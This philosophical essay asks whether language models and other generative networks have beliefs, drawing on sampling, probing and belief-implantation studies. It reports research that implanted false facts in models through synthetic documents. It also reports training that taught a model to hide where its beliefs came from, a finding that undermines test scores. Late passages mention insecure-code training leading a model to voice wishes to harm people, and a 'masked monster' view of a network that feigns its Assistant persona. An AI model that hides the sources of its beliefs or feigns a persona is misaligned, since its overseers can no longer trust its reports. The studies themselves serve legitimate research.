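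Li, He and Li (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Beyond Calibration*. They gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, 160 items that each had exactly one correct label out of three, such as "supports", "contradicts" or "neither" for the relation between two sentences. For each label, they asked whether it was true that the label applied and, separately, whether it was true that the label did not apply. They measured the probability that the first word of the reply was "yes", which for a one-word answer is close to how often the model would say yes at a temperature of 1. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.29 on average. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model leaned towards "no" on both questions.

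Some systems do better. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, was off by only 0.06. Li and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

People give incoherent probabilities too, so incoherence alone doesn't show that a model has no credences. Icard attributes some of people's inconsistencies to the different internal models they build for different wordings of a question. The same might be true of a language model, since each prompt produces its own distribution over answers. But Matta and colleagues found that rewording a factual question changed the main model's confidence by 0.16 on average. If each wording has its own propensity, sampling alone can't determine which propensity is the model's credence.

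Between a correct and an incorrect answer, the correct one still had the larger share of the samples about 82% of the time, while the model's own ratings of its answers did little better than chance. A frequency can be a useful sign that an answer is right without being a degree of belief.

### Asking for a random number

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), Jang, Kim and Lee tested whether models can sample at the frequencies a prompt asks for. They mostly used GPT-4o at a temperature of 1, with 200 separate calls for each task. When they asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, the model returned 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. For a coin flip, it returned heads 85% of the time.

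They also asked GPT-4o to return outcome A with probability 0.7 and outcome B with probability 0.3. It returned A every time. When they swapped the probabilities, it returned B every time. The instruction therefore affected the output, but the model always gave the more probable outcome instead of varying its answers in the requested proportions.

Raising the temperature wouldn't have fixed this. The model's odds in favour of A were about 665 to 1 before the researchers added the 70/30 instruction and about 2.5 million to 1 after. At a temperature of 2, the highest setting available, the odds with the instruction would still be about 1,600 to 1. Getting to 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17.

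GPT-4o matched the requested distribution much better when the researchers asked it to describe the distribution, either by listing the probabilities or by writing out 20 example outcomes in one reply, than when they asked for single draws. They measured the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the produced and requested probabilities, so producing 100/0 when asked for 70/30 gives an error of 0.3. Averaged over five tasks, the error was 0.03 for descriptions and at least 0.43 for single draws, even with prompts that explained the problem or set out a procedure for choosing at random. The lists of 20 came out in nearly the same order each time, as if the model had planned the proportions, so they weren't really sets of random draws.

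The success of the descriptions is less impressive than it looks, because the model only had to restate a target given in the prompt. A harder test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys, with the real results as the target. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the distribution of answers to each question, and separately had it answer as 100 different people and pooled the replies. The error was 0.22 for the descriptions and 0.46 for the pooled answers. The model evidently had information about public opinion that its sampling frequencies didn't reflect.

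The random-number result matters less for Icard's view than it may seem to. People asked for a random number from 1 to 10 choose 7 too often, but nobody concludes that they expect a fair lottery to favour 7, because picking a number isn't a judgment about how likely something is. The survey result is more relevant, but the distribution the model describes isn't a credence either. "About 30% of Americans agree" is a claim about Americans, and someone can be completely certain of it. The experiment does show that a model can have information about chances and proportions that it can describe, but that barely shows in how often it gives each single answer. The same is true of the person who knows the die is five-sixths red and says red every time.

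Varying the prompt restored some of the missing variation. When Jang and colleagues changed the order of the options, the question's phrasing and the position of the persona description between calls, the error of the pooled answers fell from 0.46 to 0.36. On two smaller models, the pooled answers also moved closer to the distribution each model gave when asked to describe it. The dependence on wording that Matta and colleagues count as a failure therefore carries some information. If a post-trained model's uncertainty shows up in its answers at all, it may show up more across different prompts than across repeated samples from the same prompt.

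### Whether base models fit better

Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on five stated distributions:

| Model family | Average error, base | Average error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

In another family, OLMo-2, the researchers could measure the error after each stage of post-training. It was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example dialogues, 0.41 after training on preferences, and 0.44 after training with rewards for answers that a program can check. Additional training on ordinary text and code did not have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained this way had an error of 0.17. The researchers gave the base models worked examples and the post-trained models chat prompts, which might have accounted for part of the gap. But when they kept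 the prompt the same and gradually added the weight changes from post-training, the error still rose.

The training objectives help explain this. Suppose that in some context the next word is "mat" 70% of the time and "sofa" 30% of the time. A base model's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that occurred. The average penalty is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the model is overconfident and gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the average rises to 1.39. If a training program instead rewards the model for producing the right word, always producing "mat" gets more reward than matching the frequencies, as in the guessing experiment.

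Base models fit Icard's picture better in one respect, because training pushes their sampling propensities towards the real frequencies of what comes next. But they are far from perfect at producing requested frequencies. All three base models had errors of 0.30 or more on both of the harder five-option distributions, and the post-trained Llama did better than its base version on the 70/30 task. Matta and colleagues didn't include base models in their main comparison, so their results don't show whether base models' frequencies are more coherent.

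The models in Jang and colleagues' main experiments are also old. GPT-4o and all the models in the base comparison date from 2024. When the researchers repeated some tests on newer models, GPT-5.4 gave its most common number, 73, in only 11% of calls, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 every time. GPT-5.4's answers still differed from three of the five stated distributions by more than 0.2. Post-training therefore does not always make a model collapse onto one answer, though some models from 2025 still did.

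Even a perfect base model would only partly fit Icard's account. Its probabilities respond to evidence, since they change with the preceding text, but it has no aims for them to serve. An assistant that books flights or writes programs comes closer to having aims, but post-training has made its frequencies a worse guide to its uncertainty. The base model's propensities are also still about text. A good base model will almost always name Canberra as the capital of Australia when it continues an encyclopedia entry, but it should produce Sydney much more often when it continues the quiz answers of a student whose other answers are all wrong.

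## What theories of belief require of a network

A student who writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia usually believes it, and would address a letter for the Australian parliament to Sydney. A language model may also continue her quiz answers with "Sydney", but it is unclear whether its other outputs would be consistent with Sydney being the capital.

According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), no theory of belief is universally accepted. Three theories matter most for networks. Dispositionalism holds that believing something means being disposed to act and reason as if it were true. Interpretationism holds that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it predicts its behaviour well. Representationalism holds that the system must contain an internal state that represents what it believes and plays the right part in its thinking.

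On all of these theories, it matters what a system does with its information. Generative networks differ a lot in what happens to a sample once it exists:

| System | What it takes in | What happens to a sample | Does later behaviour depend on the sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | Random numbers | The program displays it | No |
| Hinton's digit network | Images of digits, or a label | The program displays it | No |
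| Language model | Text | It becomes part of the text the model continues | Yes |

Suppose a language model is planning a visit to the Australian parliament and samples the sentence "The parliament is in Sydney". It will probably then look for hotels in Sydney, and the plan will work only if the sentence is true. StyleGAN's image of the red-haired girl has no such effect on what it generates next, because it starts its next face from new random numbers.

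### Dispositions to act

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes a dispositionalist definition of belief by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Roughly, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. For example, the student's letter would reach the parliament if Sydney were the capital. If she wanted it to go astray, the same belief would lead her to send it somewhere else. Stalnaker therefore defines belief and desire together.

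It is hard to find a desire in StyleGAN. Training made its pictures harder to tell from photographs, and one could call that a goal. A picture of a girl who doesn't exist can look exactly like a photograph, so whether she existed made no difference to that goal. General facts about faces did matter, because the discriminator would have learned to reject red-haired faces if nobody had red hair. After training, StyleGAN uses what it learned about hair only to draw it.

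The digit network can also classify images, and it labels an image of a looped 2 as "2". A postal worker who reads a 2 on an envelope also identifies the digit, and then puts the letter in the right sack. If engineers connected the network to a sorting machine, its labels would guide action too, and a wrong label would send a letter to the wrong town. But these labels concern images that somebody gives the network. When it generates an image of a 2, nothing it does depends on whether anyone ever wrote that 2.

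A language model has many more of the relevant dispositions. It can answer questions about Canberra, draw conclusions from the answers and use them in a travel plan. Its desires are less clear. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore focus on language agents, programs that combine a language model with a memory and a planning procedure. Their main example is a 2023 experiment by Park and colleagues, who put such agents in a simulated town called Smallville.

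Each agent has a file of sentences about what it has observed. The program uses the language model to pick out the important ones, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the day. One agent's initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited residents around the town, asked what activities they would like and added their answers to the plan.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent built from a language model, a memory file and a planning program believes something when a sentence in its memory file says so. The language model wrote many of those sentences, so they are samples. If it writes down the wrong date for a party, the agent will invite people for that date, so the agent's behaviour clearly depends on whether its samples are true. However, the believer is the whole agent, not the network alone. Without the memory file and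 planning program, the same network would produce the same sentence but not act on it.

### Facts implanted by training

A belief should show up in many different situations, so one answer is weak evidence of it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied this by trying to make language models believe 24 false claims. Some were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were subtle technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The rest were plausible but false news, set either before the model's training data ended (that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022) or afterward (that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025).

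For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, set in a world where the claim is true. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this method with editing the model's weights directly and with stating the claim in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 prompts.

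One false claim was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F rather than 350°F. To find out how widely the model applied it, the researchers asked the model for things like code for a smart oven, safety rules for a bakery kitchen, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth better, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

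They also challenged the models. They told a model that its training had included something false and asked it to say what it actually believed. They asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim. In another test, a second model argued against the claim over four turns of conversation.

Most of the claims implanted with documents held up under all these tests, and in the debates the models' responses often defended them with details from the documents. The absurd claims were much less robust. Claims stated in the prompt influenced the models' code and estimates, but the models' responses often abandoned them when challenged. Editing the weights worked badly on nearly every test.

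The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism, in which someone with only some of the dispositions typical of a belief is a borderline case of a believer. That seems the right description of this model, because it is hard to see what would justify picking one of the two behaviours as showing what it "really" believes.

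The success in implanting false claims about events after the training data ended is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, so the model often assigned a higher probability to the false version, in which the event didn't happen, before they had implanted anything.

Holding on to a claim under pressure isn't always a sign of belief, because beliefs should also respond to evidence. Slocum and colleagues had a model, Qwen3-32B, reason about its implanted claims for up to 1,200 tokens (words or word fragments), which had almost no effect on whether it held to them. In one case it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F. It also made little difference whether the documents used to implant the claims quoted well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, whereas a person would care who was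 making the claim.

Some results look more like a response to evidence. False claims were harder to implant when the original model assigned them a lower probability, and this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in success on most measures. The new documents seem to have competed with what the model had already learned.

Researchers can also train a model to pass tests like these. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a single model that would believe any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, placing the relevant claim before each document. They then counted how often the model acted on a new claim without mentioning that the claim came from the prompt. On simple questions, this happened in 9% of the original model's answers, 65% after training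 on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

The model still gave up its claims under pressure more easily than models trained on one claim each. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded it for not mentioning the prompt, which raised its scores on some tests. They warn that this makes the scores harder to trust. The training may have made the model believe the claims more deeply, or only taught it not to say where they came from. A dispositionalist can reply that more varied tests would tell the two apart, but this holds only if nobody has trained the model on those tests too.

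### One number behind sixteen answers

Interpretationism, as Daniel Dennett held it, counts a system as a believer if we can predict it well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This avoids the question of what a model "really" believes. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase et al., 2021) quotes his remark that we could call a raccoon's state a "registration" or a "data-structure" instead of a belief, but we would still use the logic of belief to work out what the raccoon will do.

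On some versions of this view, a thermometer would have beliefs. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain, Dennett avoids this by attributing beliefs to a system only if doing so explains it better than treating it as a physical object or a designed device. By that standard, StyleGAN has no beliefs about the girl, because saying that it believes in her doesn't help predict its next picture. Saying that the digit network "thinks this is a 2" does help predict which label it will choose, but saying that it "classifies this as a 2" works just as well.

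The early evidence on language models was discouraging. Hase and colleagues tested models with around 100 million weights, tiny by current standards, trained to answer questions or judge claims true or false. When the researchers reworded a question, the models gave the same answer 69.5% of the time on one set of questions and 25.8% on another. When a model correctly judged a claim, such as that a viper is a vertebrate, it also correctly judged a consequence, such as that a viper has a brain, 85.6% of the time. But a model that denies that a viper has a brain should also deny that it is a vertebrate, and the models drew this kind of conclusion only 16.5% of the time.

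Hase and colleagues also changed a model's answers one at a time and recorded which other answers changed as a result. They could see no reason for most of these connections. Predicting these models by treating them as rational would not have worked well.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine newer models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They supposed that a model has a single degree of belief about each case, a number z between 0 and 1, and tested whether z could predict the model's answers to many different questions about the case.

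The researchers used three kinds of cases, with 500 of each. Some were patients from an American health survey, who might have chronic kidney disease. Others came from games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The rest were social science experiments, where the model had to judge which of two conditions would give the higher average result. The researchers asked 16 questions about each case at a temperature of 1.

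Three of the questions asked how likely something was, for instance that the patient had kidney disease. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no rule for deciding, and the other 12 stated four rules in three ways each. For example:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one.
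- A bet wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

The bet pays on average if 4p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is above 20%. Anyone who cares only about average results should therefore say yes to all three in the same cases.

For each decision question, Smolin and Wilder used a formula that relates z to the chance of a yes. In terms of odds, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), it is

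odds of yes = (odds of z / odds of t)ᵇ

Here t is the value of z at which the model is equally likely to output yes or no, and b measures how sharply the probability of yes changes around that threshold. If t is 0.2 and b is 3, a model with z = 0.3 outputs yes 83% of the time, and one with z = 0.1 outputs yes 8% of the time.

This formula allows credences to differ from sampling frequencies. The person who has a credence of 5/6 that the painted die will land red, but says red every time, has a z of 5/6, a threshold of one half and a very large b. So the test could find a degree of belief in a model whose sampled answers hardly vary.

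Smolin and Wilder estimated the thresholds and slopes on some of the cases. For new cases, they worked out z from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then worked out z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would get half. They also explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable.

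For the strongest models, the method still worked well on a type of case and a wording of the rule that it had not been fitted to. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. Estimating z only from the model's stated probability kept over 90% of the predictive power for the best models. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently, but the strongest models showed little of this difference.

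These results count against the idea that capable models have no stable view of a case and respond only to the wording. But a simple medical calculator that calculated a probability from a patient's details and compared it with the threshold would pass the test perfectly. An interpretationist can say that we don't need to attribute beliefs to the calculator because its formula explains its output, whereas nobody has such a formula for GPT-5.6 Terra. On this view, whether a model has beliefs depends partly on whether we have a better explanation of it, which seems odd.

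The questions were also narrow, since each had two possible truths and called for a single decision. Smolin and Wilder say other kinds of task still need testing. They kept only cases where a model gave usable answers to all 16 questions, which removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

The prompts also included an instruction to write out reasoning before each answer. A model might write down an estimate and then apply the rule to it, in which case part of its consistency comes from text it has just sampled.

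Another of their experiments shows that this sampled reasoning affects the model's later estimates. They took 30 cases of each kind, had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, and sampled five probability estimates after each piece. About half of the variation in the estimates for a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. On an interpretationist view, then, a model can form a belief by sampling. For example, it writes an argument that a certain player is probably the werewolf, and then answers as we would expect of someone who had come to suspect that player. It need not accept every sentence of the argument, since a sentence can influence an estimate for many reasons.

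### Looking for truth inside the network

Most philosophers of mind probably accept some form of representationalism, according to an estimate by Schwitzgebel that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote. On this view, a system believes something only if it has an internal state with the right content and the right role, so good predictions alone aren't enough.

StyleGAN has internal values that make the girl's hair red, and perhaps they represent red hair, but their only role is to produce the picture. The digit network better meets the condition on content because it recognizes digits as well as generating them. However, it has no state for accepting that a 2 is there rather than just representing one.

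Researchers have looked in language models for a state that marks statements as true or false. They usually use a truth probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. To build one, they collect statements they know to be true or false, run each through the model and record one layer's activations at the last word. They fit weights so that a weighted sum of the activations, s, is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts s into a probability that the statement is true.

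Suppose there are only two activations, x and y, and the fitted sum is 2x − y − 1. A statement with activations 1.5 and 0.5 has a sum of 1.5, so the probe gives it an 82% chance of being true. One with activations 0.5 and 1 has a sum of −1 and gets 27%. Real probes work the same way with thousands of activations, and their only input is the activations a statement produces in the model, not the statement itself.

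In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that examining the inside of a system is especially useful with language models, because we can read and change every activation. We can't find out what a model believes by paying it for good bets, since it can't receive the money and money might not be an incentive for it. They propose four requirements for calling an internal representation a belief, which a representation can satisfy to varying degrees.

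The first requirement is accuracy. The representation should mostly be right about things the model ought to know, since its true beliefs should help explain why it performs so well. But a probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is close to guessing, once the set included negated sentences. This happened even though the probes had received some training on other negations.

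Adding negated sentences to the training set is easy, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. Researchers need statements that everyone agrees on, and most of these are also easy to check online and believed by most Westerners. For a language model, the biggest worry is that a probe detects what people tend to write instead of what is true. The myth that humans use only 10% of their brains could help to separate the two, but researchers would have to think of every property that correlates with truth and find examples for it.

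Herrmann and Levinstein's second requirement is coherence. If a representation marks a statement as true, it should mark the negation as false and a rewording as true. Researchers can check this without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. Collin Burns and colleagues built probes largely on this idea. But a representation of what most Westerners believe can be nearly as coherent as a representation of what is true, so coherence can't show which of them a probe has found.

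Uniformity means that the same representation should work for different subjects, such as cities, plants and numbers. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found cases where it didn't, even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they want uniformity partly because it is convenient for researchers. A model might keep track of the truth using different representations for different subjects. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but there would be no single state for a probe to detect.

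The last requirement, use, bears most directly on whether truth affects what the model does. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. Researchers could change its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. Marks and Tegmark did something like this with simple true-or-false questions. Herrmann and Levinstein say there are no comprehensive tests yet for more complicated tasks, because nobody understands well enough how a model uses its information as a whole.

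Slocum and colleagues trained a standard probe on 200 ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the implanted claims. It classified most of them as true, apart from the most absurd. The claims it classified as true included some that the team had only stated in the prompt, which the models often gave up when challenged. This is a further reason for caution, since a probe can classify a claim as true even if the model later gives it up.

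They then built a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained the probe to pick out the false ones. Each time they trained it, they left out one of the 60 facts and then tested the probe on that fact. The probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all the false news from after the model's training data and three of the five items from before it.

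The documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and Slocum and colleagues think the probe may have responded to those words, so its result doesn't show that the model disbelieved the falsehoods it caught. Sutradhar and Roger used a different method, which translates activations into the words they make the model more likely to produce. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" showed up more often when the prompt contained a false claim, but this signal nearly disappeared in the model they had trained to accept such claims. That supports the view that the training changed more than how the model talks about a claim, though the loss of a sign of disbelief doesn't show that the model believes the claim.

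### The objection that models only predict text

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because fundamentally it only predicts sequences of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) quotes a similar argument by David Leslie, that such models only combine strings of symbols according to how likely they are to occur together. On this view, a model that writes "Canberra is the capital of Australia" has predicted text well without believing anything about Australia.

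Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a model is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected for leaving more descendants rather than for having true beliefs, but people ended up with many true beliefs because these helped them find food and avoid lions. Similarly, keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text.

The reply is convincing, but it shows only that predicting text doesn't rule out having beliefs. A model trained on encyclopedias and on forums where people repeat the brain myth might represent both what is true and who says what. But it might represent only who says what, with encyclopedias as one more group of speakers. Accuracy on settled facts can't distinguish these two possibilities, because encyclopedias are right about settled facts.

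Shanahan's objection that the system only predicts text is strongest for the bare model. Once a program stores the model's sentences and acts on them, as in Smallville, the system does more than predict text.

### Whether belief requires consciousness

Another objection is that only conscious things can have beliefs. Schwitzgebel's theory comes close to this. He holds that believing there is milk in the fridge includes being disposed to feel certain things, such as surprise at finding none. Someone asleep can still believe it, because she would be surprised if she woke up and found none. A system that could never feel surprise would be at most a borderline believer on this theory, even if it behaved as though there were milk.

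Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that most theories of belief don't require conscious experience. They also imagine meeting an advanced alien species. It seems we could know the aliens had beliefs while still being unsure whether their brains could produce consciousness. A supporter of Schwitzgebel might say we would assume they were conscious because they behaved so much like us. But if we later learned that they weren't, we would probably go on predicting their behavior from their beliefs, and it is unclear what we would gain by denying that these were beliefs.

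Some researchers treat action guided by beliefs as one possible sign of consciousness. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for this sign in language models, but says that finding it doesn't prove they are conscious. It also reports that cues in the prompt easily change the models' internal "belief" states, even though we expect beliefs to be stable.

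Whether language agents have beliefs and desires could matter morally, because on some theories your life goes well to the extent that your desires are satisfied. If they do have them, the agent in Smallville might have been worse off had nobody come to its party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that existing language agents have wellbeing, possibly without being conscious, though they don't claim to have proved it. Others may take this conclusion as a reason to doubt the theories that lead to it. The agent's desire for a party was a goal that a programmer had typed into its description, and many people will find it hard to believe that frustrating it would harm anyone.

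## Believing compared with imagining, supposing and playing a part

Someone who only imagines that something is true can often reason from it as well as someone who believes it. The psychologist Alan Leslie showed this with two-year-olds at a pretend tea party. The children pretended to fill two cups, and an experimenter turned one of them upside down and shook it. When asked which cup was empty, the children pointed to that one, although they didn't believe either cup had ever held anything. Similarly, a network may draw sensible conclusions from a claim without believing it, so belief has to involve more than drawing such conclusions.

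Philosophers often say that belief aims at truth. Someone who finds out that one of her beliefs is false has a reason to drop it, but a daydream can be false without being faulty. Belief also responds to evidence. Nobody can simply decide to believe that they have a million dollars in the bank, but anyone can imagine it. And a belief guides action wherever it is relevant. A woman who believes that a bridge is unsafe will avoid it on her way to work and warn her children about it. If she is playing a game in which the bridge is unsafe, she avoids it only until the game ends.

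Supposing is a more limited attitude than imagining. A mathematician can suppose, without picturing anything, that there is a largest prime number, derive a contradiction, and then drop the supposition. Similarly, when Slocum and colleagues challenged models on false claims that came only from the prompt, the models often gave them up.

### Whether dreamers believe their dreams

A dreaming brain produces scenes with little input from the senses, much as Hinton's digit network does when it runs freely. Patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome usually learn that their visions are unreal, but dreamers seldom notice that they are dreaming. On the orthodox view, dreamers believe what they dream. Descartes relied on this view when he recalled being convinced in his sleep that he was sitting by the fire in his dressing gown, though he was undressed in bed.

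The philosophers Ernest Sosa and Jonathan Ichikawa argue that dreams are imaginings rather than beliefs. Sosa distinguishes what happens in a dream from what happens while a person is dreaming. If a man dreams that he robs a bank, he robs it only in the dream. Likewise, if he dreams that a lion is chasing him and that he believes it, he may believe it only in the dream. While dreaming, he keeps the beliefs he went to bed with, such as that his clothes are on the chair. If dreaming involved real belief, as the orthodox view holds, he would have to believe both that he is in bed and that he is running from a lion.

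Ichikawa also cites psychological research by David Foulkes, who woke children from the stage of sleep in which adults dream most. The youngest seldom reported dreams, and children with better visual and spatial skills reported more. These findings make sense if dreaming depends on the ability to form mental images, which develops slowly. They would be more surprising if dreaming were like perception, which already works well in small children.

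It is still disputed whether dreamers believe what they dream. Supporters of the orthodox view, that they do, can point to the relief a woman feels when she wakes from a dream that she missed an exam. Films can also frighten people who don't believe them, but a filmgoer knows she is in a cinema. Dreams can guide actions too, since some people lack the paralysis that normally accompanies dreaming and throw punches at attackers they dream about. On the other hand, if the exam hall turns into a swimming pool, the dreamer usually carries on without reconsidering anything. That is unlike ordinary belief, although people with delusions don't respond to evidence either.

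For a network that runs without input, the imagination view fits better. In Icard's machine for imagining rooms, 44% of the rooms with a sink have no stove. While the machine produces such a room, its weights still make stoves more likely in rooms with sinks, just as the dreamer keeps his belief about his clothes during the dream. Training also tends to make a Boltzmann machine's fantasies less probable, whereas someone who believed her dreams would come to expect more events like those she dreamed.

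StyleGAN may not even imagine the faces it produces. On Sosa's view, a dreamer has real beliefs as well as the ones in the dream. StyleGAN has no waking life in which it takes anything to be true, so its faces are more like mental images that nobody believes or imagines.

A language model that starts without a prompt resembles a dreamer more closely, because each sentence it samples affects the next. If it begins a news report about a flood in a town that doesn't exist, it will probably go on to mention rescue boats. But a novelist who invents a flood also has to write about its consequences, so this consistency doesn't show that the model believes the flood happened.

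### A Moon made of cheese

Most generation starts from a prompt, and a prompt works much like a supposition. Suppose a user gives a language model this text to continue: "In this story the Moon is made of cheese. The astronaut picked up a handful of the ground and found that it was". The model gives "cheese" a probability of 0.9. Without the first sentence, it gives "cheese" 0.001 and "dust" 0.6. (These numbers are invented too.)

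A person's credences can have the same pattern. Let A be the proposition that the Moon is made of cheese, and B the proposition that a handful of its surface is cheese. The credence that both are true is

P(A and B) = P(B | A) × P(A)

Someone might have a credence of 0.9 in B when supposing that A is true, but a credence of only one in a billion in A itself. Her credence that both are true is then 0.9 in a billion, so she is nearly certain that they aren't, despite the high conditional probability. The model's probabilities for the next word are always conditional on the text so far, and none of them measures how credible that text is.

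The table is conditional on a text that begins by saying the Moon is made of cheese, not on the Moon actually being made of cheese. The Moon is about 3.3 times as dense as water, and cheese is only slightly denser than water, so a cheese Moon of the same size would have about a third of the mass and would raise tides about a third as high. A physicist who supposes that the Moon is cheese should therefore expect smaller tides. But in a children's story about a cheese Moon, the tides are probably normal, and a good language model will continue the story accordingly.

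Prompting Stable Diffusion for a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse makes such a picture highly probable, but it doesn't mean that the generator expects to find astronauts on horses. The prompt fixes a condition and the generator fills in the rest, as Hinton's digit network does when its label is held at 2.

Prompts can also contain statements that aren't part of a story, such as "My flight leaves at six", which the model should treat as information. In probability theory, learning A and supposing A involve the same arithmetic, since both replace P(B) with P(B | A). But a person who learns A keeps the new probabilities, while a person who supposes A later returns to the old ones. By this standard, a language model with fixed weights and no memory only supposes what is in its prompt, because it retains none of it when the next conversation starts.

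Requiring a belief to last seems too strict, since a person with severe amnesia can believe for ten minutes that his flight leaves at six. A fairer test is whether the model uses the content only within the story or supposition that introduced it. If the user writes "The story is over. What is the Moon really made of?", a good model will answer "rock", whatever the story said. But if the user has said that his flight leaves at six and then asks when to leave for the airport, the answer should still depend on that time. A sceptic can object that the question about the real Moon only sets up another supposition, that the text is now a factual conversation. The debate about role-play centres on whether a model has any point of view outside all such suppositions.

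### The author and the characters

In a 2023 article in *Nature*, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. On this view, it can say "I believe" in character without having a matching belief. Their example is a game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks some yes-or-no questions and gives up, and the chatbot says the object was a mouse. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may say it was a hamster, which fits the earlier answers equally well. A person who played this way would have been lying when she said she had thought of an object.

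On this account, a model doesn't settle on one character at the start either. Shanahan describes such systems as role-playing "a whole distribution of characters" at once, and the distribution narrows as the conversation goes on. A model that writes out hidden reasoning before it replies could write down "mouse" at the start, which would fix the object. So the game shows how a particular system plays, but doesn't rule out that other systems have an object in mind.

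*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author. In training, the model has to predict text by and about all sorts of people and characters. In one example, a base model continues a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, not knowing that he wants the job himself. To continue the story well, the model has to keep track of what each of them believes. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, whom users mostly talk to. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to talk about the beliefs of Linda, David or the Assistant, though it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs to the network that writes them.

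They support this with experiments on how training generalises. A model trained to write insecure code when the prompts don't request it may also start expressing a wish to harm people. This is easier to explain if the model infers what kind of character would write such code than if training only adds habits. The wider change doesn't occur when the training prompts ask for insecure code, because following instructions doesn't indicate malice. In GPT-4o, the internal feature with the strongest effect on this behaviour also responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents.

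Researchers can also weaken the Assistant character by changing a model's activations directly. In an example from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers prompted the model Gemma 2 27B to act as a judge. Without this change, it introduced itself as "Judge LawBot", an AI designed to emulate a judge. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it replied "I am Judgement."

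Comparing the network to an author still leaves the question of the network's own beliefs. Marks and colleagues point out that if a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may want the character to be wrong, or the author may be wrong too. This distinction applies to a language model only if the network can be wrong about water independently of its characters, which sounds a lot like having a false belief.

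Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has aims of its own, apart from those of the characters it plays. On one view, which they illustrate with a masked monster, the network has such aims and only pretends to be the Assistant, so what the Assistant asserts may tell us little about what the network believes. On another view, the network is more like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims itself. In that case, the Assistant may be the only candidate for having beliefs.

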